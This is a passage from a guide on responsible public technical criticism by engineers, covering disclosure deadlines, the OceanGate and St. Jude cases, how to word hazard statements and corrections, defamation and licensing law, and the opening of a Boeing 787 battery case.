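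Before setting deadlines, Google's researchers spent over a decade letting makers choose when flaws would be made public. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019, updated 2025). By July 2025, the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, and makers had fixed 95.5% of them in time. One maker had become 40% faster at responding. The team's own figures show that a deadline rarely ends with the publication of an unfixed flaw, but they do not show how many flaws makers would have fixed in 90 days anyway.

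Project Zero publishes its assessment if a maker refuses to fix a flaw. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows the team to delay publication to prevent harm to users on a very large scale, but the team has made only five such exceptions in 12 years and lists them publicly.

A deadline works only if the recipient believes the sender will publish when it passes. Project Zero's deadlines are believable because it has a long record of publishing on time, but an engineer writing to a bridge owner for the first time has no such record. Copying the regulator into the first message helps, because the regulator then knows about the report whatever the engineer does next.

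Deadlines can also distort a maker's priorities. Silvanovich reports that makers worried a very short deadline would lead them to fix the flaws Project Zero had reported ahead of more serious ones, or to give up on meeting it. Similarly, a city with 500 bridges could send its inspectors to the bridge a famous engineer has threatened to post about instead of the one in the worst condition. The engineer can reduce this risk by asking when the city plans to inspect the bridge and accepting a later date if the city gives a good reason.

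### What does not carry over to bridges and aircraft

A software maker can send a fix to millions of users overnight, but strengthening a bridge can take years, and an airline may have to ground each aircraft to replace a part. Anthropic accepts that even some software, such as in critical infrastructure, cannot always be fixed in 30 or 45 days, and says it will agree a timetable with the maker in those cases.

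The deadline an engineer gives a bridge owner before going public should apply to the first protective step, not the repair. The owner may need two years to replace an anchorage but can inspect it, close the bridge or lower its weight limit by the next day. Similarly, software makers sometimes switch off a faulty feature until they have a fix.

The reason for secrecy is also different. Publishing a software flaw can help attackers use it, but publicity does not make a crack in a bridge grow faster. Unless someone could use the information for sabotage, the main reason to tell a bridge owner privately is to find out whether the engineer is wrong. Once the engineer has checked the claim and the owner has had time to act, there is little reason to keep it private until the repair is finished, since people may want to avoid the bridge in the meantime.

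A suspected fault in a structure is also harder to check than one in software. A software researcher can usually trigger the flaw and send the maker instructions for reproducing it. Silvanovich notes that Project Zero's deadline assumes reports of that quality, and that makers can reasonably treat poor reports differently. An engineer who has only a photograph of an anchorage can't demonstrate the fault in this way, so the owner's answer matters more.

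Just announcing that a problem has been reported causes more alarm in some fields than in others. Project Zero names the product and its maker within about a week of reporting a flaw but withholds the technical details, a practice Willis (2025) introduced as a trial. This alarms few people, because all complex software has flaws. But if a bridge engineer posted that they had "reported a safety concern" about a named bridge and would explain in 90 days, people would reasonably be frightened and have no way to judge the risk. The engineer should either keep the concern private for now or publish enough for people to act on.

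### The letter to OceanGate, 2018

OceanGate planned to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in *Titan*, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. At a conference in February 2018, submersible specialists discussed how to stop the expeditions or at least make them safer. Will Kohnen, who chaired the Marine Technology Society's committee on submersibles, drafted a letter to OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush. It was signed by more than 20 people according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), and by more than three dozen according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *OceanGate was warned of potential ‘catastrophic’ problems with Titanic mission*.

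In the letter (Marine Technology Society, 2018), the signers warned that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could have results ranging from minor to catastrophic, but they did not identify a faulty part. They objected that the company advertised *Titan* as meeting or exceeding the standards of DNV-GL, a body that certifies ships and submersibles, but did not appear to intend to follow its rules. They asked for a programme of prototype tests that DNV-GL or a similar American body would review and witness.

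The society's board thought the letter fell outside its by-laws, so the society never formally sent it. Rush received a draft anyway and telephoned Kohnen to complain. Kohnen later told Reuters that they had "agreed to disagree" (Marine Technology News).

On 18 June 2023 *Titan* imploded on its way to the wreck, killing Rush and the four other people aboard. The Coast Guard called the deaths preventable. It concluded that the first failure was probably in either the carbon-fibre hull near the front or a glued joint there. It blamed inadequate design and testing, among other causes. No outside body had certified or inspected the submersible. The NTSB largely agreed, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025).

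The signers' main criticism was therefore right, even though the hull that imploded was a replacement for the one they had worried about. OceanGate had found a large crack in the first hull in May 2019 and later retired it. A prediction about a flaw in that hull would have been little help in judging its replacement, but the request for independent testing applied to both.

A narrower warning, about *Titan*'s acrylic window, was a less accurate prediction of the accident. An outside engineer analysed the window without charge and sent OceanGate the results through Kohnen in January 2018. The analysis suggested that the window would probably fail after several full-depth dives (Kemper Engineering Services' *TITAN MBI Kemper Engineering Testimony Presentation* (2024)). The results were a good reason to test or replace the window, even though the Coast Guard later traced the implosion to another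 part.

The letter had two weaknesses. The signers wrote mostly about the damage an accident could do to their industry and only briefly about the people inside the submersible. Some of them ran submersible companies, so Rush could easily treat the letter as competitors protecting their business. The more serious weakness was that the signers asked Rush to confirm that he saw the benefit of following accepted standards without setting a deadline or saying what they would do if he didn't answer. The letter did not become widely known until *Titan* disappeared, more than five years later.

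The signers had time to do more, because OceanGate did not plan to leave for the *Titanic* until June 2018. They could have asked Rush to reply by the end of April, sent a copy of the letter to the Coast Guard and published it if he refused independent testing. By then they also had good reason to expect him to refuse.

Telling a regulator might not have been enough. In January 2018 OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations days after he submitted a report listing problems with the submersible. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, and OceanGate sued him. OSHA had a backlog and never began its investigation. An OSHA investigator emailed the Coast Guard about the case, but a later forensic search by the Coast Guard found that the email had not arrived. The director, who never contacted the Coast Guard himself,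 withdrew his complaint in December, worn out by the legal battle. Coast Guard investigators called the episode a missed opportunity, because early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or abandon its *Titanic* plans.

An engineer who reports to a regulator should ask for a case number, confirm that the agency has authority over the product, and call again if nobody replies. When several agencies might be responsible, the engineer should contact each of them directly.

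The OceanGate case also shows what can happen to a warning that stays private. In April 2019 an experienced submersible owner joined a test dive and heard sharp cracking sounds. He wrote to Rush that the sounds suggested a local defect in the hull, and asked what would make Rush stop diving. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives. The company found the crack weeks later, but told customers it had cancelled that summer's expedition because of a problem with the support ship.

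Nobody can know whether publishing the 2018 letter would have saved anyone. Rush was willing to risk his own life, and the waivers his customers signed described the submersible as experimental. But a customer who had read the letter could at least have asked who had tested the hull.

### Publishing first: St. Jude Medical, 2016

In 2016 MedSec, a small security company, found flaws in pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, without telling St. Jude. Muddy Waters bets against companies by selling borrowed shares, and it profits if it can buy them back at a lower price. MedSec's pay depended partly on how much Muddy Waters made.

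On 25 August Muddy Waters published a report claiming that attackers could make the devices malfunction or drain their batteries by exploiting weaknesses in the transmitter patients kept at home. The firm disclosed its bet and left out the details an attacker would need. St. Jude's shares fell by about 5% that day. MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, argued that St. Jude had neglected security for years and might have suppressed the findings if MedSec had reported them privately.

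Within days, researchers at the University of Michigan showed that some of the published evidence was inconclusive. Muddy Waters had presented error messages as signs that an attack had crashed a device. The Michigan team got the same messages from a working device that was not connected to a heart.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, nevertheless confirmed in January 2017 that the transmitter had a serious flaw. An attacker could use the flaw to drain an implanted device's battery or deliver inappropriate pacing or shocks. The FDA knew of no patient who had been harmed. St. Jude released a fix for the transmitter the same day.

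In April 2017 the FDA sent a warning letter to Abbott, which had bought St. Jude that January. The agency found that the company had not properly taken account of an outside security assessment it had commissioned in 2014. In August the FDA announced an update for the pacemakers themselves, which covered about 465,000 devices in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic to get it, and the update carried a small risk of making the device malfunction.

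MedSec was therefore right that the devices had serious flaws, and its fear that St. Jude would do too little was reasonable. That fear justified going to the FDA with a deadline, but not going public without either the FDA's assessment or the company's reply. Patients learned of the danger more than four months before a fix was available. The Muddy Waters report included a cardiologist's advice to unplug the home transmitters, which also let doctors monitor patients remotely. In October St. Jude recalled some defibrillators because their batteries could run out early, a fault that home monitoring could help detect. Patients who had followed the advice would have lost some of that protection.

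Disclosing the bet helped readers, but it did not remove the conflict of interest. If MedSec had told St. Jude first, the company could have fixed the flaw or answered the weaker claims before publication, and the shares would probably have fallen less. The people deciding whether to warn the company therefore stood to make more money by not doing so. An engineer in that position should let someone without a stake choose when to publish.

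### What a statement should contain

A sound statement about a hazard or a possible cause tells readers:

- what the author examined, and when
- what the author has not seen
- the author's relevant experience
- any interest the author or their employer has in the outcome
- the claim, and how confident the author is in it
- other explanations that fit the same evidence
- what would change the author's mind
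- the date of the statement

It does not say whose fault the problem is.

Engineers often put the limitations in a final paragraph, where an editor is likely to cut them. Putting the main limitation in the same sentence as the claim is safer. For example, "The crack may be deep, though I cannot tell from a photograph" is harder to quote misleadingly than "The crack may be deep" followed by three sentences of qualification.

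A number such as "20%" is a useful way to express confidence if the engineer can explain where it came from, for example from inspection records of similar bridges. Otherwise it makes the engineer seem to know more than they do. A plain comparison is often better, such as "most cracks like this are shallow, but a deep one would be dangerous".

Under "What would change the author's mind", the author should name something that could really happen, preferably soon, such as an inspection report. It should not be a standard nobody can meet, such as proof that every part of the bridge is safe.

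### An example: rewriting a post

Suppose the engineer in the footbridge example is angry and writes this:

> Everyone is asking why the footbridge fell. The anchorages had rusted through, obviously. The other two are death traps as well. Any first-year student could see it. The designers are incompetent and should lose their licences. Share this before someone else dies!

The engineer has seen news photographs of the collapse and has taken one picture of a surviving bridge. After calling the owner and the state transport department and waiting a day, they could publish this instead:

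> **3 June, 1 p.m.** The Mill Lane footbridge is still open. On the morning of 2 June I photographed what looks like a 20 cm crack in its east anchorage, which helps hold the cables that support the deck. Most cracks like this are shallow, and this one may only be in the surface coating, but a deep crack could bring the bridge down and I cannot tell the depth from a photograph. I have designed footbridges for 30 years, and my firm has competed with this bridge's builder for work. I have not seen the bridge's drawings or inspection records, and I do not know why the other bridge fell. I told the owner and the state transport department about the crack yesterday, and neither has told me that anyone has inspected the anchorage. I think the owner should close the bridge until someone has inspected it. Until then, I would use the signalled crossing 200 metres north. If an inspection finds the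 crack is shallow, I will say so here.

| In the first version | In the second | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "The anchorages had rusted through, obviously" | The engineer does not know why the bridge fell | The engineer had no evidence that could separate corrosion from other causes |
| "The other two are death traps" | One crack in one anchorage of one named bridge | The photograph shows nothing about the third bridge, and an inspector needs to know where to look |
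| "Any first-year student could see it" | Thirty years' experience, but no drawings or records | Readers need to know what the engineer is qualified to judge and what they have not seen |
| "The designers are incompetent and should lose their licences" | Removed | Poor maintenance or a vehicle could have caused the crack, and blame would not help anyone inspect it |
| "Share this before someone else dies!" | A request to the owner and a safer route for pedestrians | People who avoid the bridge still have to cross the road |
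| No mention of the engineer's firm | The firm has competed with the builder | Readers can decide how far to discount the claim |
| No date or sign of prior notice | The time of the post, and who was told and when | The owner may inspect the bridge an hour later, and people will still be sharing the post |

The second version is longer and will probably attract fewer readers. But it is more useful to the owner, and the engineer will not have to withdraw it if the crack turns out to be shallow.

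If the owner replies that an inspector has already checked the anchorage, the engineer should ask for the date and the finding. If the answer is satisfactory, the engineer may not need to post.

### Answering a reporter

An interview gives the engineer less control than a post, because someone else chooses which sentences to use. Before agreeing, the engineer can ask what the story is about, who else the reporter has spoken to and whether the interview will be live. They should also disclose any interest they have in the matter at the start and ask the reporter to include it.

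Written answers to a reporter are safest on a technical subject because they leave a record and give the engineer time to check figures. But they make it harder for the reporter to ask follow-up questions, which often reveal that an explanation was unclear. A good compromise is to talk by telephone and then email two or three sentences that the reporter can quote.

Many news organisations do not let sources approve quotations, because a source might withdraw something embarrassing. Reporters are often more willing to read back a technical passage to check its accuracy. The engineer should ask for this before the interview and correct only errors. In Case 88-7, NSPE's board expected reasonable steps towards accurate reporting, and a read-back is one such step.

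Some questions invite a guess, so it helps to prepare answers in advance.

| The reporter asks | The engineer can say |
|---|---|
| "Was it corrosion?" | "I don't know. The broken surfaces may show that, and the investigators have them." |
| "Could corrosion do this?" | "Yes, and so could an overload or a faulty weld. I have no evidence that favours one of them." |
| "If you had to guess?" | "I'd rather not. People would take it as a finding." |
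| "Would you walk across the other two?" | "I know of a crack in one and have asked the owner to inspect it. I have no information about the other." |
| "Were the designers negligent?" | "I've seen nothing that would let me judge that." |

The second question is the most dangerous because the true answer is yes, and an engineer who stops there may see the headline "Corrosion could have caused collapse, expert says". Naming other possible causes in the same answer makes that headline harder to write. On the last question, the engineer should not clear the designers either.

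An engineer who has nothing useful to add can decline a reporter's request for comment and suggest someone better qualified. If the reporter only needs to know how an anchorage works, the engineer can explain that and say clearly that the explanation is not a theory about the collapse.

### Correcting the record

An engineer who comments early should expect to revisit the statement when the preliminary report, the public docket and the final report appear. It helps to save the original wording and set a reminder to check it each time, because the engineer may have forgotten exactly what they said by the time the final report comes out.

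If the owner inspects the anchorage and finds a shallow crack, the engineer should publish a correction the same day, because people may still be avoiding a safe bridge. If the owner or designer disputes the claim, the engineer can publish their reply next to it, as CERT/CC does with replies from software makers.

A correction should appear wherever the original did and identify the exact claim that was wrong:

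> **Correction, 5 June.** On 3 June I wrote that the crack in the Mill Lane footbridge's east anchorage might be deep. The owner's inspector measured it yesterday and found that it is only in the surface coating. This crack does not make the bridge unsafe to use. I have left my original post below.

Deleting the post would leave uncorrected copies in circulation, and editing it without a note would confuse anyone who had read the first version. The engineer should also send the correction to the owner, the regulator and any reporter who quoted the claim.

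If an inspection finds nothing wrong, the engineer who asked for it does not need to apologise, as long as the evidence at the time justified asking. But if the engineer also blamed the designer, they owe the designer an apology at least as public as the accusation.

An engineer whose criticism seems to have been confirmed should check whether investigators found the same cause. Suppose an engineer said that corrosion had weakened an anchorage, and investigators later found that the anchorage was the first part to fail, but because of a bad weld. The engineer identified the right part but the wrong cause, and should say so before using the case as proof of good judgement.

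## Legal risks of public technical criticism

A prompt correction limits the harm from a mistaken statement, but the product's maker can still sue. Such suits are hard to win in the United States, but they can be very expensive to defend. What follows is not legal advice. State laws differ, so an engineer who plans to accuse a named firm or person should first ask a lawyer who knows the local law.

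### What the plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to someone other than its subject, that harms the subject's reputation. Product disparagement, also called trade libel, is a false statement about goods that costs the seller money. The claim that a bridge's anchorages are cracked is about a product, whereas the claim that its designer knew they were too weak is about a person. A false statement about a product can also defame the firm if readers would take it to mean the firm is dishonest or incompetent.

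How much the plaintiff must prove depends partly on who they are. Public officials and public figures must show "actual malice", meaning the critic knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Actual malice does not require ill will. Carelessness is not enough to prove it, because courts look for evidence that the critic seriously doubted the statement and published it anyway.

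| Who sues, and over what | What they must usually prove about the critic's state of mind |
|---|---|
| A public official or public figure, over reputation | Actual malice, by clear and convincing evidence |
| A private person, over reputation, on a matter of public concern | Some fault, usually negligence; actual malice for punitive damages or for damages without proof of loss |
| A company, over a product | Actual malice in most courts that have faced the question, along with proof of financial loss |
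| A company, over a rival's advertising | Nothing; an honest mistake can be enough |

The third row relies on the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a non-profit that gives journalists legal help. The committee notes that some of those courts only assumed the rule applied.

A large manufacturer may count as a public figure, but a staff engineer who signed the drawings probably doesn't, so the engineer could win a defamation suit more easily than the manufacturer could. Blaming that engineer by name is also the accusation an outsider is least able to support.

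In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs who sue the media over a statement on a matter of public concern to prove that it was false. The Court left open whether the same rule applies to other defendants, such as an engineer posting on a personal account. Lower courts have often treated these defendants like journalists. In *Obsidian Finance Group v. Cox* (2014), for example, a federal appeals court held that a blogger could not be liable without fault. An engineer would still be wise to keep the photographs, notes and calculations behind a statement, in case they have to prove it.

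Writing privately to the designer carries less legal risk than posting publicly. A letter that only the designer reads is not defamation, because defamation requires the statement to reach someone else. Most states also protect honest reports to a regulator, though a critic who knowingly lies loses that protection.

### Why "in my opinion" gives no immunity

In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a newspaper column about Michael Milkovich, an Ohio wrestling coach. After a brawl at a school match, Milkovich testified at a hearing and later in court. The columnist wrote that anyone who had attended the match knew Milkovich had lied under oath. An Ohio court rejected Milkovich's suit because it considered the column opinion. It relied on an earlier ruling that readers expect exaggeration on a sports page.

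The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that they know facts showing that Jones lied, and can do him as much damage as someone who leaves out the first three words. A court could also check the accusation that Milkovich had lied by comparing what he had said on the two occasions.

The Constitution still protects statements that nobody could prove false, and exaggeration that no reasonable reader would take literally. The Court had held in an earlier case that a newspaper could report people calling a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail", because readers would understand that nobody was alleging a crime. *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co* (Parker, 2009) quotes two legal scholars who found that most later courts probably reached the same results they would have reached without the Milkovich ruling.

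| Statement | Likely treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the ugliest footbridge in the county" | Protected | Nobody could prove it false |
| "In my opinion the designer faked the load calculations" | Possible defamation | The calculations could prove it false |
| "I think the owner has known about the crack for years" | Possible defamation | It implies evidence that the speaker has not disclosed |
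| "This photograph shows a crack in the anchorage, so I think the owner should close the bridge" | Protected if the photograph shows what the engineer says it does | Readers can see the basis and judge it for themselves |

The last statement is safer because the engineer has disclosed its basis, which is also good technical practice. Judge Alex Kozinski explained the legal reason in his dissent in *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (2003), quoting two earlier rulings by the same court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Readers who see only an opinion may imagine facts that do not exist, but if the writer gives the true facts, they can decide whether those facts support the opinion.

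Disclosing the facts behind an opinion does not protect a critic who gets those facts wrong or leaves out important ones. The US Supreme Court warned in *Milkovich* that an opinion may still imply a falsehood if the stated facts are "either incorrect or incomplete". Suppose an engineer publishes a photograph of a crack on an anchorage but omits the owner's reply that an inspector found the crack only in the surface coating. Every published fact is true, but readers would wrongly conclude that the owner had done nothing.

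### Bose v. Consumers Union: one imprecise phrase

In May 1970, *Consumer Reports* reviewed the Bose 901, an unconventional loudspeaker. It reported that individual instruments "seemed to grow to gigantic proportions and tended to wander about the room", and that a violin seemed 10 feet wide. It advised buyers to listen to the speaker before deciding. Bose asked the magazine's publisher, Consumers Union, for a retraction. Consumers Union refused, and Bose sued it for product disparagement.

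The review was based on a listening test by two people. One of them, an engineer named Arnold Seligson, supervised the test and wrote in his report that the instruments tended to wander "around the room", which an editor changed to "about the room". At the trial, Seligson testified for almost six days. Asked to draw what he had heard, he sketched the sound moving back and forth along the wall between the two speakers.

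The trial judge accepted that instruments had seemed large and seemed to move, but found that the phrase "about the room" was false. The judge did not believe Seligson's claim that he had meant "along the wall", and concluded that he must have known the phrase was wrong when he wrote it. Another judge calculated that Bose had lost 824 sales because of the phrase, at a profit of $129 each, and awarded the company about $115,000, including expenses.

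An appeals court reversed the judgment, and in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the reversal. Seligson had chosen his words badly and then refused to admit it, but that did not prove he had known of the mistake when the article came out. The Court thought some error was inevitable in describing something so ambiguous. It also held that appeals judges must examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves. It did not decide whether the actual-malice rule applies to product disparagement, because Bose had not contested the point on appeal.

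Consumers Union won after a 14-year dispute over one phrase. If Seligson had put his drawing in the original report, he or an editor would probably have noticed that the phrase did not match it. Engineers should record what they observed before they try to describe it vividly, then compare the published wording with the record. "Two of us listened" would also have been more accurate than calling the two listeners a "panel", which the trial judge found misleading, though it did not make Consumers Union liable.

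### Suzuki v. Consumers Union: a changed test

In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small sport utility vehicle, "not acceptable" because it "rolls over too easily". Before the formal tests, a Samurai had tipped onto its side at about 15 mph with a staff member driving. The magazine then ran the Samurai and three competitors through a course where drivers had to swerve around an obstacle and return to their lane. Kozinski's dissent quotes the magazine's account of the results.

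| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard course: 60 feet to swerve out and 60 feet to return, with the usual drivers | All four vehicles passed at 52 mph or more |
| Standard course, with a driver who did not normally test on it | At 45 mph, two of the Samurai's wheels lifted about a foot |
| Harder course: 110 feet in total instead of 120, with the obstacle three feet further left | The Samurai tipped onto its safety supports at about 40 mph; the other three stayed stable |
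| Harder course, with an updated Samurai | It tipped at 38 mph |

The magazine mentioned the review again in an anniversary issue, and in 1996 Suzuki sued for product disparagement, alleging that the tests were rigged. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2000, but a divided appeals panel revived it two years later. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supported the magazine in court, the panel held that a jury could find that Consumers Union had "sought to produce a predetermined result". Suzuki's evidence included the change of test course and staff remarks during the tests, such as "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will."

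In 2003 the full appeals court declined to rehear the case, with 11 judges dissenting. Judge Kozinski, one of the dissenters, argued that Consumers Union had told its readers it changed the test, and that a researcher who sees a sign of danger should redesign the test to look for it. He contrasted Consumers Union with NBC, which had secretly attached rockets to General Motors trucks to make them explode in a crash test.

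The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2003, and the companies settled in July 2004, so no jury decided whether the review was false or the test unfair. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit* (2004), neither side paid the other or admitted fault, and they issued a joint statement that Consumers Union had not meant to suggest that the Samurai rolls over easily in ordinary driving. Consumers Union wrote in a note with the online copy of its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2013) that it had retracted nothing and stood fully behind its tests.

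Kozinski was right that changing a test to investigate a hazard is good engineering. But Consumers Union designed the harder course after seeing how the Samurai behaved, so the course could have been better at exposing the Samurai's weaknesses than the other vehicles'. The results supported the claim that the Samurai tipped in a swerve that three competitors completed without tipping. Some readers could have taken "easily" to describe how often the Samurai would tip on ordinary roads, which the results did not show.

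An engineer who has to change a test partway through should write down the reason before running the new version, test every product with it and publish the results of both versions. Recording the runs is useful, but the recordings will also capture any jokes the testers make, which could be used against them in court. The engineer should also recheck an old claim before repeating it, because repetition can restart the time limit for a suit. Suzuki, for example, sued eight years after the original review.

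### Competitors and false advertising

Competitors face an extra risk under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. Section 43(a) (15 U.S.C. § 1125(a)) lets a company sue anyone who misrepresents its products in "commercial advertising or promotion". The company must generally show that the statement is false or misleading, that it matters to buyers and that it has caused or is likely to cause commercial harm. It does not have to prove actual malice. A court can order the competitor to stop, hand over profits and pay up to three times the damages.

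In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), a federal appeals court held that a plaintiff can defeat a competitor's advertising claim such as "tests prove our battery is safer" by showing that the tests do not prove it. The plaintiff does not also have to show that the product is no safer.

An engineer's answer to a reporter's question about a rival's product is usually not advertising, but it may become advertising if the engineer's employer uses it in sales material. In *Gordon and Breach v. American Institute of Physics* (1994), a publisher of physics journals sued over surveys that rated its journals as poor value. Two non-profit physics societies, whose own journals scored well, had published the surveys. The judge ruled that the Lanham Act did not cover the original articles but could cover the societies' later use of them to promote their journals to librarians. An engineer at a competing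 firm should therefore keep technical criticism out of sales material unless the firm can prove it.

Publishing the data also reduces the legal risk. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug maker sued over a journal article in which research sponsored by a competitor favoured that competitor's treatment for premature babies. The appeals court held that conclusions on a disputed scientific question are not false advertising if the authors describe their data and methods accurately and have not faked the data.

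### Laws against suits meant to silence critics

Some companies sue to make a critic spend money, whether or not they expect to win. Such a case is called a SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation". Most US states have passed laws against them. In California, section 425.16 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows the critic to ask the court early on to strike out the claim. If the claim arises from speech on a public issue, the company has to show that the claim will probably succeed. Most evidence-gathering stops until the court rules on the request. If the court strikes out the claim, the company usually has to pay the critic's legal fees.

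Anti-SLAPP laws let people who are sued over public statements seek early dismissal, but some states have no such law and others protect only a narrow range of speech. Federal courts disagree about whether to apply these laws, which generally do not cover federal claims such as those under the Lanham Act. California's law also does not protect many statements that sellers make to customers about a competitor's products.

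### Licensing laws

A licensing board can take action against a critic over an opinion that harmed nobody's reputation. Many states require a licence to practise engineering, and some boards have treated giving an engineering opinion in public as practising engineering.

Oregon's engineering licensing board fined Mats Järlström $500 for publicly criticising the standard formula for timing yellow lights and for calling himself an engineer. He had studied electrical engineering in Sweden and worked in electronics in Oregon, but had no engineering licence there. After his wife received a red-light camera ticket in 2013, he spent three years studying the formula and found that it did not allow for drivers who slow down to turn. He shared his findings with reporters, other engineers and the board.

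Järlström sued, and the board refunded the fine and conceded that it had violated his rights. In *Järlström v. Aldridge* (2018), the latest decision in the case, federal magistrate judge Beckerman also struck down Oregon's restriction on the word "engineer". The title "professional engineer" is still reserved for licensed engineers, and Beckerman left the state's general ban on unlicensed practice in place. NSPE has stressed that the ruling was limited. Järlström may discuss his theories on traffic lights freely, but if he does so while working for a body that sets their timing, a licensed engineer must review the work and take responsibility for it. In 2020 the Institute of Transportation Engineers included his extension of the formula in its guidance.

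Wayne Nutt worked as a chemical engineer from 1967 to 2013 without a licence, which North Carolina did not require for his job. In retirement he pointed out errors in local development plans. He later agreed to testify as an expert for homeowners who blamed a badly designed drainage system for flooding during Hurricane Florence, and wrote a report on how much water one pipe could carry. North Carolina's board told him that the report and his testimony were unlicensed engineering, a criminal offence under section 89C-23 of the state's General Statutes.

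In *Nutt v. Ritter* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held that the state could not apply its licensing law to unlicensed experts' engineering reports. The state's engineering board wanted to ensure that experts were competent, but had not shown that it seriously considered less restrictive ways of doing so, such as relying on its existing ban on unlicensed people using an engineer's official stamp. The board did not appeal in time, so the decision stands, according to *Victory for North Carolina Engineer in First Amendment Case* (2024), an announcement from Nutt's lawyers at the Institute for Justice.

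The same board won a related case a few months later. In *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter* (2024), a drone pilot wanted to make maps for customers without a surveyor's licence. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the licensing requirement (Bland, 2024, *NC License Law Didn't Violate 1st Amendment, 4th Circ. Finds*). The Fourth Circuit's decisions bind the trial court that ruled for Nutt, so *Nutt* may not protect paid technical work that an unlicensed engineer in North Carolina does outside court.

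On 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court strengthened protection for professionals' speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, it held by 8 to 1 that strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, applied to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy when a licensed counsellor only talked to clients (Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026)). Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the ruling will affect other kinds of professional speech. The ruling should make it harder for a licensing board to punish an engineer for the content of a newspaper interview, but states can still require a licence to design a bridge.

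None of these cases involved a board disciplining a licensed engineer for commenting without knowing the facts. Until a court decides such a case, a licensed engineer should assume that the state's conduct rules apply to public statements. An engineer who is unlicensed, or licensed in another state, should say so and should not offer services in the same statement.

### How England differs

In England and Wales, a critic who relies on the truth of a statement has to prove it. The Defamation Act 2013 gives critics several other protections:

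- **Serious harm (section 1).** The statement must have caused serious harm to the claimant's reputation, or be likely to. A business must show serious financial loss.
- **Honest opinion (section 3).** The statement must be recognisable as opinion and indicate its basis at least in general terms, and an honest person must have been able to hold the opinion on facts that existed at the time. The defence fails if the critic did not really hold the opinion.
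- **Public interest (section 4).** The critic must have reasonably believed that publishing a statement on a matter of public interest was in the public interest. This can protect a statement that turns out to be false.

Under section 4, courts consider all the circumstances, which can include whether the critic checked the claim and asked the company for a response. Notifying the company before publication is therefore useful evidence in England as well as good practice. Section 6 also protects peer-reviewed articles in scientific and academic journals, unless the author acted with malice.

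A company that sues over a product instead of its reputation can claim malicious falsehood, for which it must prove both falsity and malice.

An American engineer whose post is read in England could be sued there, but under section 9 of the Defamation Act 2013 an English court will hear a claim against someone who lives abroad only if England is clearly the most appropriate place for it. The SPEECH Act, a 2010 federal law, also stops American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the critic would have lost in an American court too. The SPEECH Act does not protect property the engineer owns in England.

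### Where law and ethics part

Lawful criticism can still breach a code of ethics. The majority in NSPE's Case 25-5 faulted Engineer T's video even if its claims were true. In an American court, the truth of those claims would defeat a defamation suit. In Case 84-6, the board found that a candidate acted unethically by accusing a factory of callous disregard for its workers, but a court might well treat the phrase as exaggeration or opinion. The law allows people to be rude and unfair about public matters because judges might otherwise suppress criticism that turns out to be right. A professional society can expect more of its members because expulsion is usually the harshest penalty it can impose.

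Following a code does not prevent a lawsuit. According to a newspaper report that Kozinski cited, Consumers Union had spent more than $10 million by September 1999 defending the Suzuki case and a similar one brought by Isuzu. The two car makers had spent more than $25 million. A magazine publisher may survive such costs, but an individual engineer might have to withdraw an accurate warning because they cannot afford to defend it in court.

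An engineer can prepare for a defamation claim by checking their insurance before publishing. Many home insurance policies do not cover defamation unless the owner has bought extra cover, and an employer's policy may not cover comments made in a personal capacity. If the manufacturer's lawyers demand a retraction, the engineer should keep all notes and messages, ask which statement is supposedly false and check it again. The engineer should correct any real mistake the lawyers identify, but a demand that names no false statement is not a reason to withdraw a hazard warning.

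## A worked case: criticism of the Boeing 787 battery in 2013

In January 2013 Elon Musk publicly criticised the battery in Boeing's 787 airliner, about three weeks after one of the batteries caught fire. His statement is a useful test of the norms for outside critics because he competed with Boeing, he was partly right, and investigators later examined the battery in far more detail than any outsider could.

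### Two failures in nine days

On 7 January 2013, a Japan Airlines 787 was parked at a gate in Boston after a flight from Tokyo. After the passengers and crew had left, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin, and a mechanic found two small flames at the front of a battery case. One firefighter suffered a minor burn when the battery, in his words, "exploded". The airline had owned the aircraft for 18 days, according to the NTSB's final report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

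On 16 January, the pilots of an All Nippon Airways 787 received a smoke warning while climbing away from Yamaguchi, Japan, and made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. Four of the 137 people on board suffered minor injuries on the evacuation slides. The aircraft's main battery had failed. It was the same model as the battery that failed in Boston, which was used to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail.

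The FAA grounded American 787s the same day, and regulators elsewhere followed. Airlines had only 50 of the aircraft in service. The grounding lasted more than three months, according to AIN's *Japan Fails To Isolate Cause of 787 Battery Meltdown* (2014).

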